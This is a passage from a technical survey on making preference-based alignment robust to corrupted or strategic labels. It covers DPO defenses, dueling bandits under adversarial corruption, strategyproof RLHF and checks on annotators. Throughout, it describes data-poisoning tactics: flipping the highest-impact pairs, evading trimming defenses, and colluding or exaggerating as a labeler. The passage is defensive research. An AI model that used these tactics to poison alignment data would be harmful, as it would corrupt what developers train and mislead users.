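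The targeted attack chooses pairs by both the size and the direction of their shift, so many of its flips fall on pairs that Trim-K keeps. Compared with DPO under the same penalty, trimming lowered the divergence by only 9.3%, and soft trimming by 4.9%. An attacker who knows that the developer uses Trim-K has good reason to avoid the highest-scoring pairs.

The test with 30% flips is deliberately severe, and Yang and colleagues do not present it as an estimate of real attacks. They also varied the number of flips on this dataset and two others, HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback-Binarized. With 20% to 30% flipped, both defenses that used the penalty stayed closer to the clean policy than ordinary DPO did. With fewer flips, discarding data and adding the penalty could do more harm than the attack. A developer who expects a small attack may therefore do better without trimming.

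The choice of K involves a similar trade-off. If K is below the true number of flips, the guarantee does not hold, and if it is too high, the method unnecessarily discards clean comparisons. The proofs also require log-linear policies. Yang and colleagues ran preliminary experiments with small nonlinear policies but leave guarantees for them to future work. The defense succeeds if its policy is close to the one DPO would have learned from the unattacked labels, so if those labels favor padded answers, even a perfect defense preserves that preference.

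### Distributionally robust DPO

Distributionally robust methods take the dataset as an approximation to the distribution that matters. They consider every distribution within some distance of the data, known as the uncertainty set, and usually train for the worst one. If Kullback-Leibler divergence measures the distance, each distribution in the set is a reweighting of the existing labeled pairs. In its penalized form, training for the worst case replaces the average loss with

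ρ · log[ average of exp(ℓ/ρ) ]

where ℓ is the DPO loss on a pair and a smaller ρ allows more extreme reweighting. This gives each pair a weight proportional to exp(ℓ/ρ). With ρ = 1, a reversed label on a pair that the policy orders correctly by a gap of 3 gets 20 times the weight of a correct label on the same pair. Training for the worst case therefore amplifies wrong labels. It suits distribution shift, where the labels are sound but the policy will serve people whose views are rarer in the data. Yang and colleagues put *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) in this category.

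They place Dr. DPO, a 2024 method by Wu, Xie and colleagues, among the defenses against random noise. It reverses the signs and minimizes

−ρ · log[ average of exp(−ℓ/ρ) ]

so that each pair's weight is proportional to exp(−ℓ/ρ) and surprising labels lose influence. In effect it trains for the most favorable reweighting of the data instead of the least favorable one.

For a single comparison with many labels, if the ordinary fit gives a gap of d, Dr. DPO gives d·ρ/(ρ − 1) for ρ above 1 and an infinite gap for ρ at or below 1. With clean votes of 80 to 20 and ρ = 2, the gap is therefore 2.77 instead of 1.39. Some stretching is useful after random flips. A flip rate of 20% shrinks the gap of 1.39 to 0.75, and ρ = 2.19 restores it. But flips shrink gaps unevenly, and Dr. DPO cannot undo this because it stretches every gap by the same factor. At the same flip rate and ρ, a true gap of 2.94 becomes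 2.22 and a true gap of 0.41 becomes 0.44.

Reweighting the data can remove the influence of wrong labels, though it cannot add correct labels that are missing. Under Huber's model, the clean distribution is always a reweighting of the corrupted one, and its divergence from the corrupted one is at most −log(1 − ε), or about 0.05 when ε is 0.05. An uncertainty set of that size around the corrupted distribution therefore includes the clean distribution, but the labels do not identify which member of the set it is.

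Neither direction of reweighting recovers the correct preference under the padding bias described earlier, where only 38% of labels favor the better, concise answer. Training for the worst case makes the policy indifferent between the two answers once the set of label distributions includes an even split. A divergence of only 0.03 is enough to include it, and enlarging the set further leaves the policy indifferent. Dr. DPO with ρ = 2 doubles the padded answer's false advantage from 0.5 to 1.

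## Guarantees when labels arrive one at a time

A learner with a finished dataset can only decide how much to trust each label, but one that collects labels as it goes can also decide what to ask next. The second learner has to perform well while it learns, because people see the answers it compares. The standard model of this situation is the dueling bandit, a relative of the multi-armed bandit problem of choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts. In each of T rounds, the learner picks two options, sees which one the labeler prefers, and incurs regret unless both options are the best one.

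Suppose the best option beats each of the others with probability 0.6, which is 0.1 above an even split. Under a common definition, regret is 0.1 for a round that compares two inferior options and 0.05 for a round that compares the best option with an inferior one. Regret is zero only when the learner compares the best option with itself, which yields no information. A useful algorithm has sublinear regret, meaning that total regret over T rounds grows more slowly than T, so the average regret per round falls toward zero.

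### What choosing the questions changes

A learner that chooses its own comparisons can return to doubtful pairs. An adversary who can flip 100 labels can reverse almost any preference on a pair that has 150. If the learner collects another 10,000 labels on that pair, those flips change the measured preference rate by only about 1 percentage point.

The same freedom lets early corruption steer the learner's later questions. Saha and Gaillard (2022), in *Versatile Dueling Bandits*, analyze a simple algorithm for clean labels that compares the remaining options in turn and permanently drops any option that clearly loses to another. With two options and a 5% allowed chance of failure, an option that loses its first 30 comparisons is dropped. If the better option would have won 18 of them, an adversary can remove it by flipping those 18 labels. The learner never asks about that option again,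 so later clean labels cannot correct the mistake. If each round adds 0.1 to the regret, the total over a million rounds is about 100,000.

### A fixed preference and a limited budget

The simplest corrupted setting has K options and true preferences that never change. One option, the Condorcet winner, beats each of the others more than half the time. Let Δ be its smallest margin above one half, which is 0.1 in the example. Before the learner picks a pair, an adversary with corruption budget C has to decide which outcomes to change.

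Agarwal, Agarwal and Patil (2021), in *Stochastic Dueling Bandits with Adversarial Corruption*, gave the first guarantee for this setting. As Saha and Gaillard restate it, the part of the regret bound due to corruption is of order K²C/Δ. Their own bound replaces this term with 2C. When all the margins are equal, it is roughly

4K·log T/Δ + 2C

plus smaller terms. With ten options, margins of 0.1 and a million rounds, the largest possible regret is 100,000. The older corruption term reaches that level at about 100 corrupted outcomes if its unstated constant is 1. The newer bound, with all its terms included, stays below it up to about 47,000, or 4.7% of the number of rounds. It is sublinear whenever C grows more slowly than T, while the older one requires C to grow more slowly than ΔT/K². The older guarantee holds with high probability, however, and the newer one only on average.

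The improvement comes from running two copies of an ordinary bandit algorithm. Each copy picks one of the two options and tries to beat the other copy's choice. The dueling regret is then the average of the two copies' regrets, so any guarantee for the ordinary algorithm carries over. Saha and Gaillard use an algorithm built for losses chosen by an adversary. It picks options at random and lowers an option's probability after losses, but never to zero, so an option that loses early can recover. The bound includes the term 2C because the proof switches from true to corrupted outcomes and back, and each switch adds at most C. The algorithm does not need to know C.

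Saha and Gaillard also ran simulations in which they flipped 20% or 40% of the labels at random. Their algorithm had the lowest regret of those tested, though every algorithm did much worse than on clean labels. These runs are weak evidence about targeted attacks, because random flips at these rates only shrink the margins (from 0.1 to 0.02 at a 40% rate).

### Uncertainty weighting

A chatbot faces a new prompt in every round and has too many possible answers to track separately, so Di and colleagues score answers with a reward that is linear in d features. Their adversary is also stronger, because it sees the chosen pair and the true label before deciding whether to flip that label.

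The algorithm fits the reward by logistic regression, using the weighting scheme that Ni and Lai later adapted. For a label with feature difference z, it computes the uncertainty

u = √(zᵀΣ⁻¹z)

where the matrix Σ summarizes the earlier comparisons, and gives the label a weight of min{1, α/u}. With one feature for each topic and z of length 1, u equals 1/√(λ + γN). Here N is the total weight of earlier labels on the topic, γ is again the smallest slope of the logistic function, and λ is a small constant that keeps u finite at the start. The table uses λ = 1, γ = 0.1 and α = 0.1.

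| Total weight of earlier labels on the topic | Uncertainty u | Weight of the next label |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| 90 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 990 | 0.10 | 1.00 |

Early labels on a topic therefore get little weight, which limits how far an adversary can steer the learner at the start. Each flip adds at most α to the learner's error, measured in units that account for coverage, so C flips add at most αC. In the example, a flip on an untested topic could add 1 if all labels had equal weight, which is ten times α.

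A smaller α gives more protection but slows learning, because honest early labels lose weight too. Di and colleagues set α to √d/(C√γ), which makes the damage from flips about as large as the ordinary sampling error. (With d = 10 and C = 100, this gives the 0.1 in the table.) In each round, the learner then picks the pair with the highest sum of estimated rewards plus a bonus for uncertainty about their difference. Its regret is at most of order

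(d√T + dC)/γ

up to logarithmic factors. Without the weights, the same analysis would multiply C by √T, so each flip would cost more the longer the learner ran.

Di and colleagues also prove a lower bound of the same order for general link functions, the functions that turn reward gaps into choice probabilities. An example shows where the dC term comes from. Suppose one of d = 100 options is worth 0.25, the other 99 are worth nothing, and C is 50. The adversary replaces the label with a coin toss in the first 50 comparisons that include the good option. Until then, every label is a coin toss, so all the options look alike. Each round compares two options, so in 1,250 rounds at most 50 options can have appeared 50 times. If the good option is not among them, the learner has incurred full regret in almost every round. Since 1,250 is dC/4, the regret is of order dC.

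This attack works because corruption counts against the adversary's budget only when the learner chooses a comparison that includes the good option. In Saha and Gaillard's setting, corrupted outcomes of comparisons that the learner did not choose also count. The same adversary would have to corrupt the good option's outcomes in every round and would soon use up its budget, which explains how their bound can avoid multiplying C by the number of options.

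For the logistic function, Di and colleagues remove 1/γ from the √T term with a second algorithm that estimates the slope at each comparison. The gain is large when rewards vary widely. If true reward gaps can reach 6, 1/γ is about 405, and the factor that replaces it is about 5. The corruption term keeps its 1/γ because the adversary can concentrate its flips on pairs with large reward gaps, where the slope is small.

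### Guessing the budget

Since α depends on C, the learner needs a limit C̄ on the number of flips it will tolerate. If C is at most C̄, the bound holds with C̄ in place of C. If C is larger, the only guarantee is that regret grows at most linearly in T.

Setting C̄ to √T doesn't change the regret bound's order of magnitude, because dC̄ then matches the d√T term already in the bound. Over a million rounds, this covers 1,000 flips, or 0.1% of the labels. Tolerating 1% means setting C̄ to 10,000, which makes the second term ten times the first even if no labels are flipped. Di and colleagues cite an earlier proof that, against an adversary who sees the learner's choices, no algorithm can be near-optimal on clean labels and also keep its regret sublinear once corruption grows well beyond √T.

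### A constant share of bad labels

Budgets that grow slowly with T suit an attacker with fixed resources. If a steady share ε of labelers is careless or hostile, C equals εT and the corruption term is dεT/γ, which is linear in T. Dividing the bound by T gives the average loss per round:

d/(γ√T) + dε/γ

The table shows the two terms for d = 10, γ = 0.1 and ε = 0.001, without constants and logarithmic factors.

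| Rounds T | Flips C | Sampling term | Corruption term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 100,000,000 | 100,000 | 0.01 | 0.10 |

Past a million rounds, further labels barely improve the bound. The lower bound also contains the term dC, so in the worst case any algorithm still has a constant loss per round. This loss corresponds to the error floor of a fixed dataset. Saha and Gaillard's bound also has a floor, 2ε per round, which is much lower because their adversary is weaker.

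### Preferences with no fixed truth

Saha, Koren and Mansour (2020), in *Adversarial Dueling Bandits*, drop the assumption that preferences are fixed. Before the first round, an adversary chooses a table of win probabilities for every round, with no limit on how much the tables differ from one round to the next.

Under these conditions, there may be no option that beats all the others, so "best" needs another definition. Saha and colleagues use the Borda score, the probability that an option beats another one drawn at random. The best option is the one with the highest total score over all rounds. It can differ from the Condorcet winner, which is the option that beats each of the others more than half the time. If A beats both B and C 51% of the time and B beats C 90% of the time, A is the Condorcet winner, but its Borda score is 0.51 while B's is about 0.70.

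Saha and colleagues prove upper and lower bounds showing that the best achievable regret is of order K^(1/3)·T^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors. Average regret per round therefore falls as T^(−1/3), so cutting it to a tenth takes 1,000 times as many rounds. In ordinary adversarial bandits, where regret grows as √T, the same reduction takes 100 times as many.

The slower rate arises because the learner has to include bad options in its comparisons. Suppose A and B tie with each other, but A beats a poor option C 90% of the time and B beats it only 80% of the time. A has the higher Borda score, but only comparisons with C can reveal this, and each one adds substantial regret. Saha and Gaillard's algorithm achieves regret of order √(KT) on arbitrary preference sequences because its regret is measured against an easier benchmark, the single option that would have done best against the learner's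 own choices. The algorithm therefore never has to learn how A and B do against C.

Neither guarantee protects a hidden true reward, because the adversary's win probabilities define which option is best.

### Labelers who improve with practice

*Learning from Imperfect Human Feedback* (Cheng, Yao and colleagues, 2024) models the errors users make while discovering their own taste, which are neither random nor hostile, as a shift in the perceived reward gap. The shift can take any form, but its size at round t is at most a constant times t^(ρ−1). This limit falls to a hundredth of its initial value by round 10,000 if ρ = 0.5, but never shrinks if ρ = 1. The total error over T rounds is at most of order T^ρ.

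Cheng and colleagues prove that even when errors are known to shrink, any learner has worst-case regret of at least order d·max{√T, T^ρ}, where d is the dimension of the space of options. This matches the order of known lower bounds for arbitrary corruption with the same total. The paper treats the match only as a hint that the two problems are equally hard, because the earlier results concern different kinds of options and rewards.

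Their algorithm, RoSMID, reaches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors when it knows ρ. It works on a continuous range of options whose reward has a single peak. In each round it compares its current option with a nearby one and uses the label to estimate which way is uphill. The proof splits the regret into two parts:

- Regret of decision is what the learner would pay even with perfect labelers. It is of order log T/η + d²ηT, where η is the step size. Small steps take a long time to reach the peak, and large steps overreact to the randomness in single labels.
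- Feedback error is the sum over rounds of b·(a − a\*), where b is the bias that labeling errors add to the estimated direction, a is the current option and a\* is essentially the best one.

The second expression shows that a given bias does less harm near the peak, because a − a\* is small there. The proof uses this repeatedly to tighten a rough bound on regret. The rough bound limits how far the learner can be from the peak, which gives a tighter bound on feedback error and therefore on regret. Each pass halves the amount by which the exponent of T exceeds ρ.

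If the errors do not shrink on schedule and ρ is unknown, the step size has to balance speed against robustness. With steps proportional to 1/√T, RoSMID keeps its regret sublinear for total corruption up to about T^0.75. Smaller steps, proportional to T^(−0.75), raise that limit to about T^0.875, but they increase the regret on some problems with clean labels from order √T to at least order T^0.75. Over a million rounds, √T is 1,000 and T^0.75 is about 32,000.

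In simulations with five dimensions and 100,000 rounds, regret grew more slowly than T^ρ for the tested values of ρ below 1, as the theory predicts. An older heuristic with no proven guarantee did about as well as RoSMID when neither was given ρ. The assumption of steady improvement fits someone learning to use a recommender system better than it fits a paid labeler near the end of a long shift, who may become less accurate.

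### Attacks on online RLHF

When an online RLHF learner acts over several steps, it may also not know what its actions lead to. Ni and Lai's tail-risk method extends uncertainty weighting to this setting. In their simulated task with 20 flips, learning the transition probabilities as well as the reward raised average regret from about 2,600–2,700 to 3,560–3,630. The version with equal weights had a regret of 5,940–6,030. When a learner ignored corruption and had to learn the transitions, its confidence sets missed the truth in all ten trials at 60 flips, compared with 80 when it knew the transitions.

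Ni and Lai allow only one label per trajectory, so their learner cannot check a suspicious answer by asking again. *Human Feedback Attack on Online RLHF* (Yang and others, 2025) presents both an attack and a defense. According to Ni and Lai, its learner can repeat queries and its attacker has a separate budget for each trajectory. If that budget is five flips, asking 100 times limits the shift in the vote to 5 percentage points. Repetition is much less useful if the attacker's budget grows with the number of queries.

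## Guarantees when labelers have an interest in the result

A strategic labeler misreports preferences to move the final policy toward what they want. Unlike noise, these misreports have a purpose, but the labeler is not a saboteur and would tell the truth if that served them equally well. Asking the same question again helps when an adversary can corrupt only a few answers, but it does not help with a strategic labeler, who can give the same misleading answer every time.

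*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies labelers who have an interest in the result using mechanism design, the branch of economics that looks for rules under which self-interested people have reason to be honest.

### When honesty is the best strategy

In their model, each of k labelers receives n fixed comparisons. All labelers judge outputs by the same features but weight them differently. An honest labeler's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model with that person's true weights. A strategic labeler picks other weights and then labels as if those were the true ones. The developer wants the policy with the highest welfare, defined as the average of the labelers' true rewards.

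A learning method is strategyproof if no labeler can expect to get a better policy by misreporting, as judged by their own true weights, whatever the other labelers submit. It is approximately strategyproof if a labeler can gain only a small amount by misreporting. Both definitions consider one labeler misreporting at a time, so they don't rule out gains for groups that misreport together.

Kleine Buening and colleagues show that two existing methods for diverse preferences are not strategyproof, meaning that a labeler can gain by misreporting preferences. One method maximizes average reward and the other maximizes the reward of the worst-off labeler. Suppose answer A has features (0.5, 0.5) and answer B has (0.75, 0). Labeler 1 cares only about the first feature and labeler 2 only about the second, each with a weight of 1. A is worth 0.5 to each labeler, while B is worth 0.75 to labeler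 1 and nothing to labeler 2, so the averaging method picks A. If labeler 1 pretends to dislike the second feature by claiming weights of (1, −1), A appears to be worth nothing to labeler 1. A's total then falls from 1 to 0.5, below B's 0.75, so the method picks B and labeler 1 gains 0.25.

One labeler can also do far more damage by overstating a preference for a feature that nobody cares about. Suppose four of five labelers care only about accuracy, with a weight of 1, and the fifth cares only about a small stylistic detail, also with a weight of 1. Answer A scores 1 on accuracy and 0 on everything else. Answer B scores 0 on accuracy, 0.01 on the detail, and 1 on bullet points, which none of the five care about. The fifth labeler labels as if bullet points had a weight of 4.1. The method then picks B because its apparent total is 4.1, compared with 4 for A. The true total falls from 4 to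 0.01, and the fifth labeler gains only 0.01.

Binary labels allow this exaggeration because the fitted model treats more consistent choices as stronger preferences. Someone with a weight of 1 picks the output that has the feature 73% of the time, and someone with a weight of 4.1 picks it 98% of the time. Kleine Buening and colleagues use an example of this form to prove that a single strategic labeler can destroy almost all the welfare, even with unlimited labels. (Their proof sums the labelers' rewards, but their definition averages them, so the absolute loss they state is k times too large. The share of welfare lost is unaffected.) Limiting the length of each labeler's weight vector to 1 would stop the attack in the example, but it would also understate the preferences of people who do feel strongly.

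### What strategyproofness costs

With k labelers, any exactly strategyproof method has a worst-case suboptimality gap of at least (k − 1)/k, on a scale where the best action is worth about 1 to each labeler. Equivalently, it can guarantee at most 1/k of the best possible welfare. With five labelers, the worst-case loss is at least 80%, and more labels or better coverage cannot bring it below that.

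The proof turns elections into reward-learning problems. Each candidate becomes an action with its own feature, and each voter becomes a labeler who values their first choice at 1, their second at just under 1 and the rest at close to 0. A strategyproof learning method would then give a strategyproof voting rule. Theorems by Gibbard and Satterthwaite show that such a rule must let one fixed voter decide, choose only between two fixed candidates, or use a lottery to pick among rules of these kinds.

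Suppose five labelers have different favorites but share a second choice that is worth almost 1 to each of them. If one labeler decides, even one drawn at random, the result is worth 1 to that labeler and almost nothing to the other four, an average of about 0.2. A rule restricted to two fixed candidates will usually miss the shared second choice when there are many candidates. The bound describes only such worst cases. If all five labelers had the same favorite, letting any one of them decide would give everyone their favorite.

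Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, study random dictatorship, the rule that lets a randomly drawn labeler decide. They assume that the developer already knows each person's weights, and they measure welfare against a coin toss between the two outputs. They prove that the rule is strategyproof but can achieve an arbitrarily small share of the best welfare. The bad cases arise when a few people care intensely about something and a large majority mildly prefers the opposite. That pattern did not appear in their four datasets of human choices, which covered kidney allocation, food donations, chatbot responses and trolley problems. The rule lost only a limited fraction of the welfare on those datasets, so it may be tolerable in practice.

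Wojtowicz and colleagues also identify a case in which ordinary pooled training is strategyproof. If labelers always choose the output they prefer, and the model will face the same mix of comparisons as in training, the fitted model has the same average effect on each person as letting a random labeler decide each comparison. Labelers this consistent have no way to exaggerate, whereas someone who would honestly pick A 70% of the time can gain influence by picking it every time. The result also assumes that the model chooses between outputs with the fitted Bradley-Terry probabilities, so it does not cover a policy trained to maximize the learned reward.

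### Averages and medians

Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid their lower bound by restricting the problem and replacing the average with a median. Suppose the only feature is 1 for concise answers and 0 for padded ones, and the developer estimates a weight on it for each of five labelers. Four prefer concise answers, and the fifth slightly prefers padded ones.

| Labelers' behavior | Estimated weights | Average | Median |
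|---|---|---|---|
| All honest | −0.5, 0.8, 1.0, 1.1, 1.3 | 0.74 | 1.0 |
| The fifth exaggerates | −6, 0.8, 1.0, 1.1, 1.3 | −0.36 | 1.0 |
| Three collude | −6, −6, −6, 1.1, 1.3 | −3.12 | −6 |
| Three share a bias of 1.5 toward padding | −0.5, −0.7, −0.5, −0.4, 1.3 | −0.16 | −0.5 |

Averaging lets one exaggerated report reverse the ranking, but with the median, the other four reports keep the result between 1.0 and 1.1, whatever the fifth labeler claims. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that every strategyproof method in their setting likewise uses the other people's reports to fix a menu of possible outcomes for each person, who then gets the one they like best.

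With several features, the method takes the median of each weight separately. Labelers could still gain by lying if the features were linked, since they might give up one to get another. Kleine Buening and colleagues therefore assume that the average features of the available policies fill a hyperrectangle, a box in which the policy can change any feature without affecting the rest. The best policy then sets each feature to its highest or lowest value, depending on the sign of the median weight. This amounts to a majority vote on each feature, so exaggerating adds no votes and voting against one's own preference can only hurt the labeler. The elections in the lower bound violate the assumption because making one candidate more likely to win makes the others less likely. Answers in ordinary language often violate it too, since an answer can't easily be both very short and very thorough.

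The algorithm, Pessimistic Median of MLEs (maximum likelihood estimates), has four steps:

1. Fit a separate logistic regression to each labeler's labels.
2. Build a confidence set around each labeler's estimated weights.
3. Take the feature-by-feature median of every combination of weights from these sets.
4. Choose the policy that does best under the least favorable of those medians.

If the developer knew the reported weights exactly, honesty would be optimal for everyone. Estimation errors can change the sign of a median and so leave some room for manipulation. With d features, and leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the gain from misreporting is at most of order

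κ·√(d/n)

where κ is large if the labeler's comparisons poorly cover the features of some available policy. Covering the best policy alone is not enough here, because a false report could steer the learner toward any policy. Labelers cannot alter κ, since it depends on the comparisons and not on the labels.

If all labelers are honest, the suboptimality gap is at most of order

√(d/k) + κ\*·k·√(d/n)

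where κ\* measures coverage of the best policy only. The same bound holds if labelers follow any weakly dominant strategy, meaning one that is never worse for them than another, whatever the others do. The first term comes from using a median where welfare is an average, and the second from estimating the weights. With ten features, 100 labelers and κ\* = 1, the first term is 0.32, and bringing the second down to 0.1 would take 10 million labels from each labeler.

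The first term also depends on an assumption that the theorem does not state. The proof assumes that the median and the average of the labelers' weights converge to the same value, which is true for symmetric distributions but not in general. If 60% of labelers have a weight of −0.1 and 40% have a weight of 1, the average is 0.34, but the median stays near −0.1 however many labelers join. The method would then choose the policy that the majority mildly prefers, even though it has lower welfare.

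### Collusion and shared bias

If three of the five labelers collude, they can move the median anywhere, as the table shows. When there are several features, even a minority can gain by trading votes. Suppose labeler 1 wants citations (weight 3) and mildly dislikes humor (−1), while labeler 2 wants humor (3) and mildly dislikes citations (−1). If everyone reports honestly, each feature loses by three votes to two, so the policy sets both to their lowest value, −1, and each of these two labelers gets −3 + 1 = −2. If the two instead report liking both features, each feature wins by three votes to two and they each get 3 − 1 = 2. This does not contradict the guarantee, because neither could have gained by lying alone.

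A shared bias has the same effect even if the labelers don't coordinate. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that paid annotators usually work inside managed production systems, often as crowdworkers or contractors. Shared working conditions could produce such a bias. In the last row of the table, three labelers overrate padding, and the median ranks the padded answer first.

### Telling careful labelers from careless ones

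Many labelers have no interest in the policy and would simply like to finish sooner. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, model an annotator who labels a fraction a of comparisons carefully and tosses a coin on the rest. A company wants to tell whether a is at least a₁ or at most a₀, for example 100% or 80%. It can make two mistakes, passing a careless annotator or failing a careful one. After n checked annotations, the two error probabilities add up to at least

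½ · exp(−n·D)

where D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the labels that annotators at a₀ and a₁ would give to one comparison. The bound holds for every possible test, including one that uses the true preference probabilities.

Close comparisons make D small because careful people also disagree about them. Assuming all comparisons are equally clear, the table gives the fewest checks that could reduce the combined error to 10% when a is 80% or 100%.

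| Careful annotators who pick the better answer | Checks needed, at least |
|---|---|
| 60% | about 1,900 |
| 70% | about 430 |
| 80% | about 150 |
| 95% | about 28 |

For three real preference datasets (PKU, Helpsteer and Ultra), Liu and colleagues calculate that checking 100 to 500 annotations brings the bound down to a reasonable level. A fourth, Skywork, needs far fewer because most of its comparisons are clear. These figures are optimistic because no real expert knows the true probabilities. A weekly check on an annotator who produces 1,000 labels a week would mean reviewing a few hundred of them, and a company that could afford that many expert judgments could have the experts do the labeling.

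One proposed test is to have annotators label some comparisons twice. If a careful annotator gives the same answer again with probability 1 − δ/2, the two labels match with probability ½ + a(1 − δ)/2, no matter how close the comparison is. The test needs no expert, and its advantage is largest on ambiguous data. It detects only inconsistency, so a strategic labeler can easily pass it, as can anyone who always picks the longer answer.

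*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) found that removing inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's harm classification on 18.6% of prompts. Random answers would mostly narrow majorities rather than reverse them, so the inconsistent annotators probably favored particular classifications. The reversals alone don't establish which classification was right.

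A company can also base annotators' pay on tests. If it pays a bonus for reaching a pass mark, annotators can reduce their effort until they are only fairly sure of passing. *How Humans Help LLMs* compares the company's payoff with what it could achieve if it observed effort. For risk-averse annotators, the shortfall shrinks as 1/√(n log n) with a bonus and as 1/n with pay proportional to the test score, where n is the number of checks. No contract improves on the 1/n rate for these annotators. Going from 100 to 10,000 checks cuts the shortfall by a factor of about 14 with a bonus and 100 with proportional pay.

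A cheaper check uses golden questions, which are comparisons with known answers hidden among the ordinary ones. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* that the answers should be clear-cut and the questions hard to recognize as tests. In their experiment with 90 paid annotators, such questions separated accurate from inaccurate annotators better than items that openly told people to choose a particular option. They used a reward model's confidence to select the questions and suggest that human experts then filter them. The filtering matters because a reward model trained on biased labels can be confident about the wrong answer.

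### Why agreement rewards shared error

Checks by experts usually score annotators by how often they agree with the expert. Let p be the probability that a careful annotator picks the first output, and q the probability that the expert does. *How Humans Help LLMs* gives the probability that their labels match as

½ + 2a(p − ½)(q − ½)

This formula does not include the true reward, so agreement is high when the annotator and expert tend to prefer the same output, whether or not it is the better one.

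In the earlier padding example, unbiased labelers pick the better, concise answer 62% of the time and biased ones 38%. The table shows scores for three labelers, first against an expert who shares the bias and then against the majority vote of a large group that shares it.

| Labeler | Agreement with biased expert | Agreement with biased majority |
|---|---|---|
| Careful and biased | 53% | 62% |
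| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% |
| Careful and unbiased | 47% | 38% |

A method that weights labelers by agreement would give the careful, unbiased labeler the lowest weight, below someone who never reads the answers. Using a majority vote as the reference makes this worse, because it removes the random variation in the group's choices but keeps the bias.

Some payment schemes have the same weakness. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists output agreement among the older ways to elicit honest judgments when nobody can check them. In its simplest form, it pays two labelers when their labels match. Two labelers who always choose the longer response match every time, so they earn the full payment without reading either response.

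## Experiments with simulated labelers

Simulated labelers let researchers compare a learned reward with the true one, which is unknown when the labels come from humans. Researchers choose a reward, such as how fast a simulated robot runs, and use a program to label pairs of outputs by that reward. They then corrupt some of the labels, train a policy on the resulting data and score the policy on the chosen reward.

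If two sets of runs differ only in label corruption, the corruption explains any consistent difference in their results. Varying the corruption rate shows how much a method can tolerate. Researchers also know which labels they corrupted, so they can check whether a method finds them. These experiments cannot show whether people make the same errors, because a simulated labeler makes only the errors it is programmed to make.

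### Close pairs and easy pairs

Many of these experiments use the labelers of B-Pref, the 2021 benchmark mentioned earlier. Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RIME*, describe five of them. The perfect labeler ("Oracle") always picks the clip with the higher total reward, and each of the others changes one habit:

- Mistake reverses the perfect answer with a fixed probability.
- Myopic gives more weight to the end of a clip.
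- Equal calls a pair a tie when the two rewards are close.
- Skip declines to answer when the clips earn little reward.

They add that Mistake proved especially damaging in the original benchmark, where reversing 10% of labels was enough to hurt performance badly.

B-Pref also has an unsure labeler, which picks the higher-reward output with probability σ(gap/τ). A higher temperature τ makes the labeler less certain. The table shows how often each labeler picks the output with the lower reward.

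| Labeler | Close pair (gap 0.5) | Easy pair (gap 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Unsure, τ = 1 | 38% | 2% |
| Unsure, τ = 3 | 46% | 21% |
| Mistake, 20% | 20% | 20% |

The unsure labeler follows the Bradley-Terry model exactly, with every reward divided by τ. Enough labels therefore recover the right ranking, and a robot trained only to maximize reward behaves the same whatever the scale of the rewards. Raising τ tests how well a method handles uninformative labels, but not how well it handles wrong ones.

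A shortsighted labeler makes a structured error because it gives more weight to later steps. Suppose each step in a 16-step clip counts half as much as the one after it. Robot A earns 1 on each of the first 14 steps, then stumbles and earns nothing on the last two. Robot B stands still until it earns 1 on each of the last two. A's total is 14 and B's is 2, but the labeler scores A at about 0.5 and B at 1.5, so it picks B every time.

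### Flipping the clearest pairs

Bukharin and colleagues tested R³M, the method that gives each label its own offset, on three simulated robots with three kinds of labeler. One was unsure, one was shortsighted, and the third, which they call irrational, reversed the labels on the clearest pairs in every batch. They trained each policy for 2 million steps with ten random seeds and divided its return by the return of a policy trained on the true reward.

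R³M beat the ordinary logistic loss in every setting except one. With the unsure labeler at τ = 2, for example, the four-legged Ant robot reached 0.85 of the normal return with R³M and 0.67 with the ordinary loss. This gain is unexpected, because the ordinary loss already assumes the right model for those labels. Capping the influence of surprising labels may help when labels are few and uninformative. Part of the gain may also come from tuning. For two of the robots, the ordinary loss had nine combinations of learning rate and training length, while R³M had 81 because of its extra parameter λ, and Bukharin and colleagues kept the setting with the best return. The results for the two methods also often overlap across seeds.

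Shortsighted labelers did only moderate harm to the HalfCheetah robot's performance. Even when each step counted only 0.3 times as much as the one after it, training with the ordinary loss kept 0.69 of the normal return, and R³M kept 0.79. The damage is probably limited because the reward model scores each step without receiving its position in the clip. The model therefore can't represent a preference for late steps, and much of the error acts like noise.

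Reversing the clearest pairs was far worse. The three settings reversed 4, 8 or 16 labels in each batch of 64. To see why the damage grows so fast, suppose that true reward gaps are spread evenly from zero to some maximum and that a linear model has the true reward as its only feature. At the start of training, each label's gradient is proportional to its reward gap, so the clearest pairs affect the model most. The table shows how much of the total gradient toward the true reward remains after the reversals, alongside the HalfCheetah results.

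| Labels reversed | Push left, random pairs | Push left, clearest pairs | Return, ordinary loss | Return, R³M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.25% | 88% | 76% | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| 12.5% | 75% | 53% | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| 25% | 50% | 12.5% | 0.09 | 0.21 |

The experiment measured returns only for reversals of the clearest pairs, not for random flips at the same rates. In the simplified model, reversing 25% of the labels removes half the push toward the true reward if the pairs are chosen at random, and seven eighths if they are the clearest. Reversing the clearest pairs eliminates the push at about 29%, and beyond that the reward model starts to learn the reverse of the true reward. With random flips, the push does not reach zero until 50% of the labels are reversed.

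R³M offered little protection at 25% corruption. With it, the other two robots reached 26% and 16% of the normal return, compared with 21% and 8% under the ordinary loss. Bukharin and colleagues describe the corruption as sublinear, as their theorem requires, because the number of reversed labels grows more slowly than the batch size. But they kept the batch size fixed, so the corrupted share stayed constant however much data they collected.

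Because the true reward was known, the experiments could also test whether the offsets find wrong labels. In the setting reported for each kind of labeler, labels with a positive offset were wrong much more often than labels with a zero offset. The method can therefore pick out suspicious labels when corruption is limited or mild.

### What random mistakes cost

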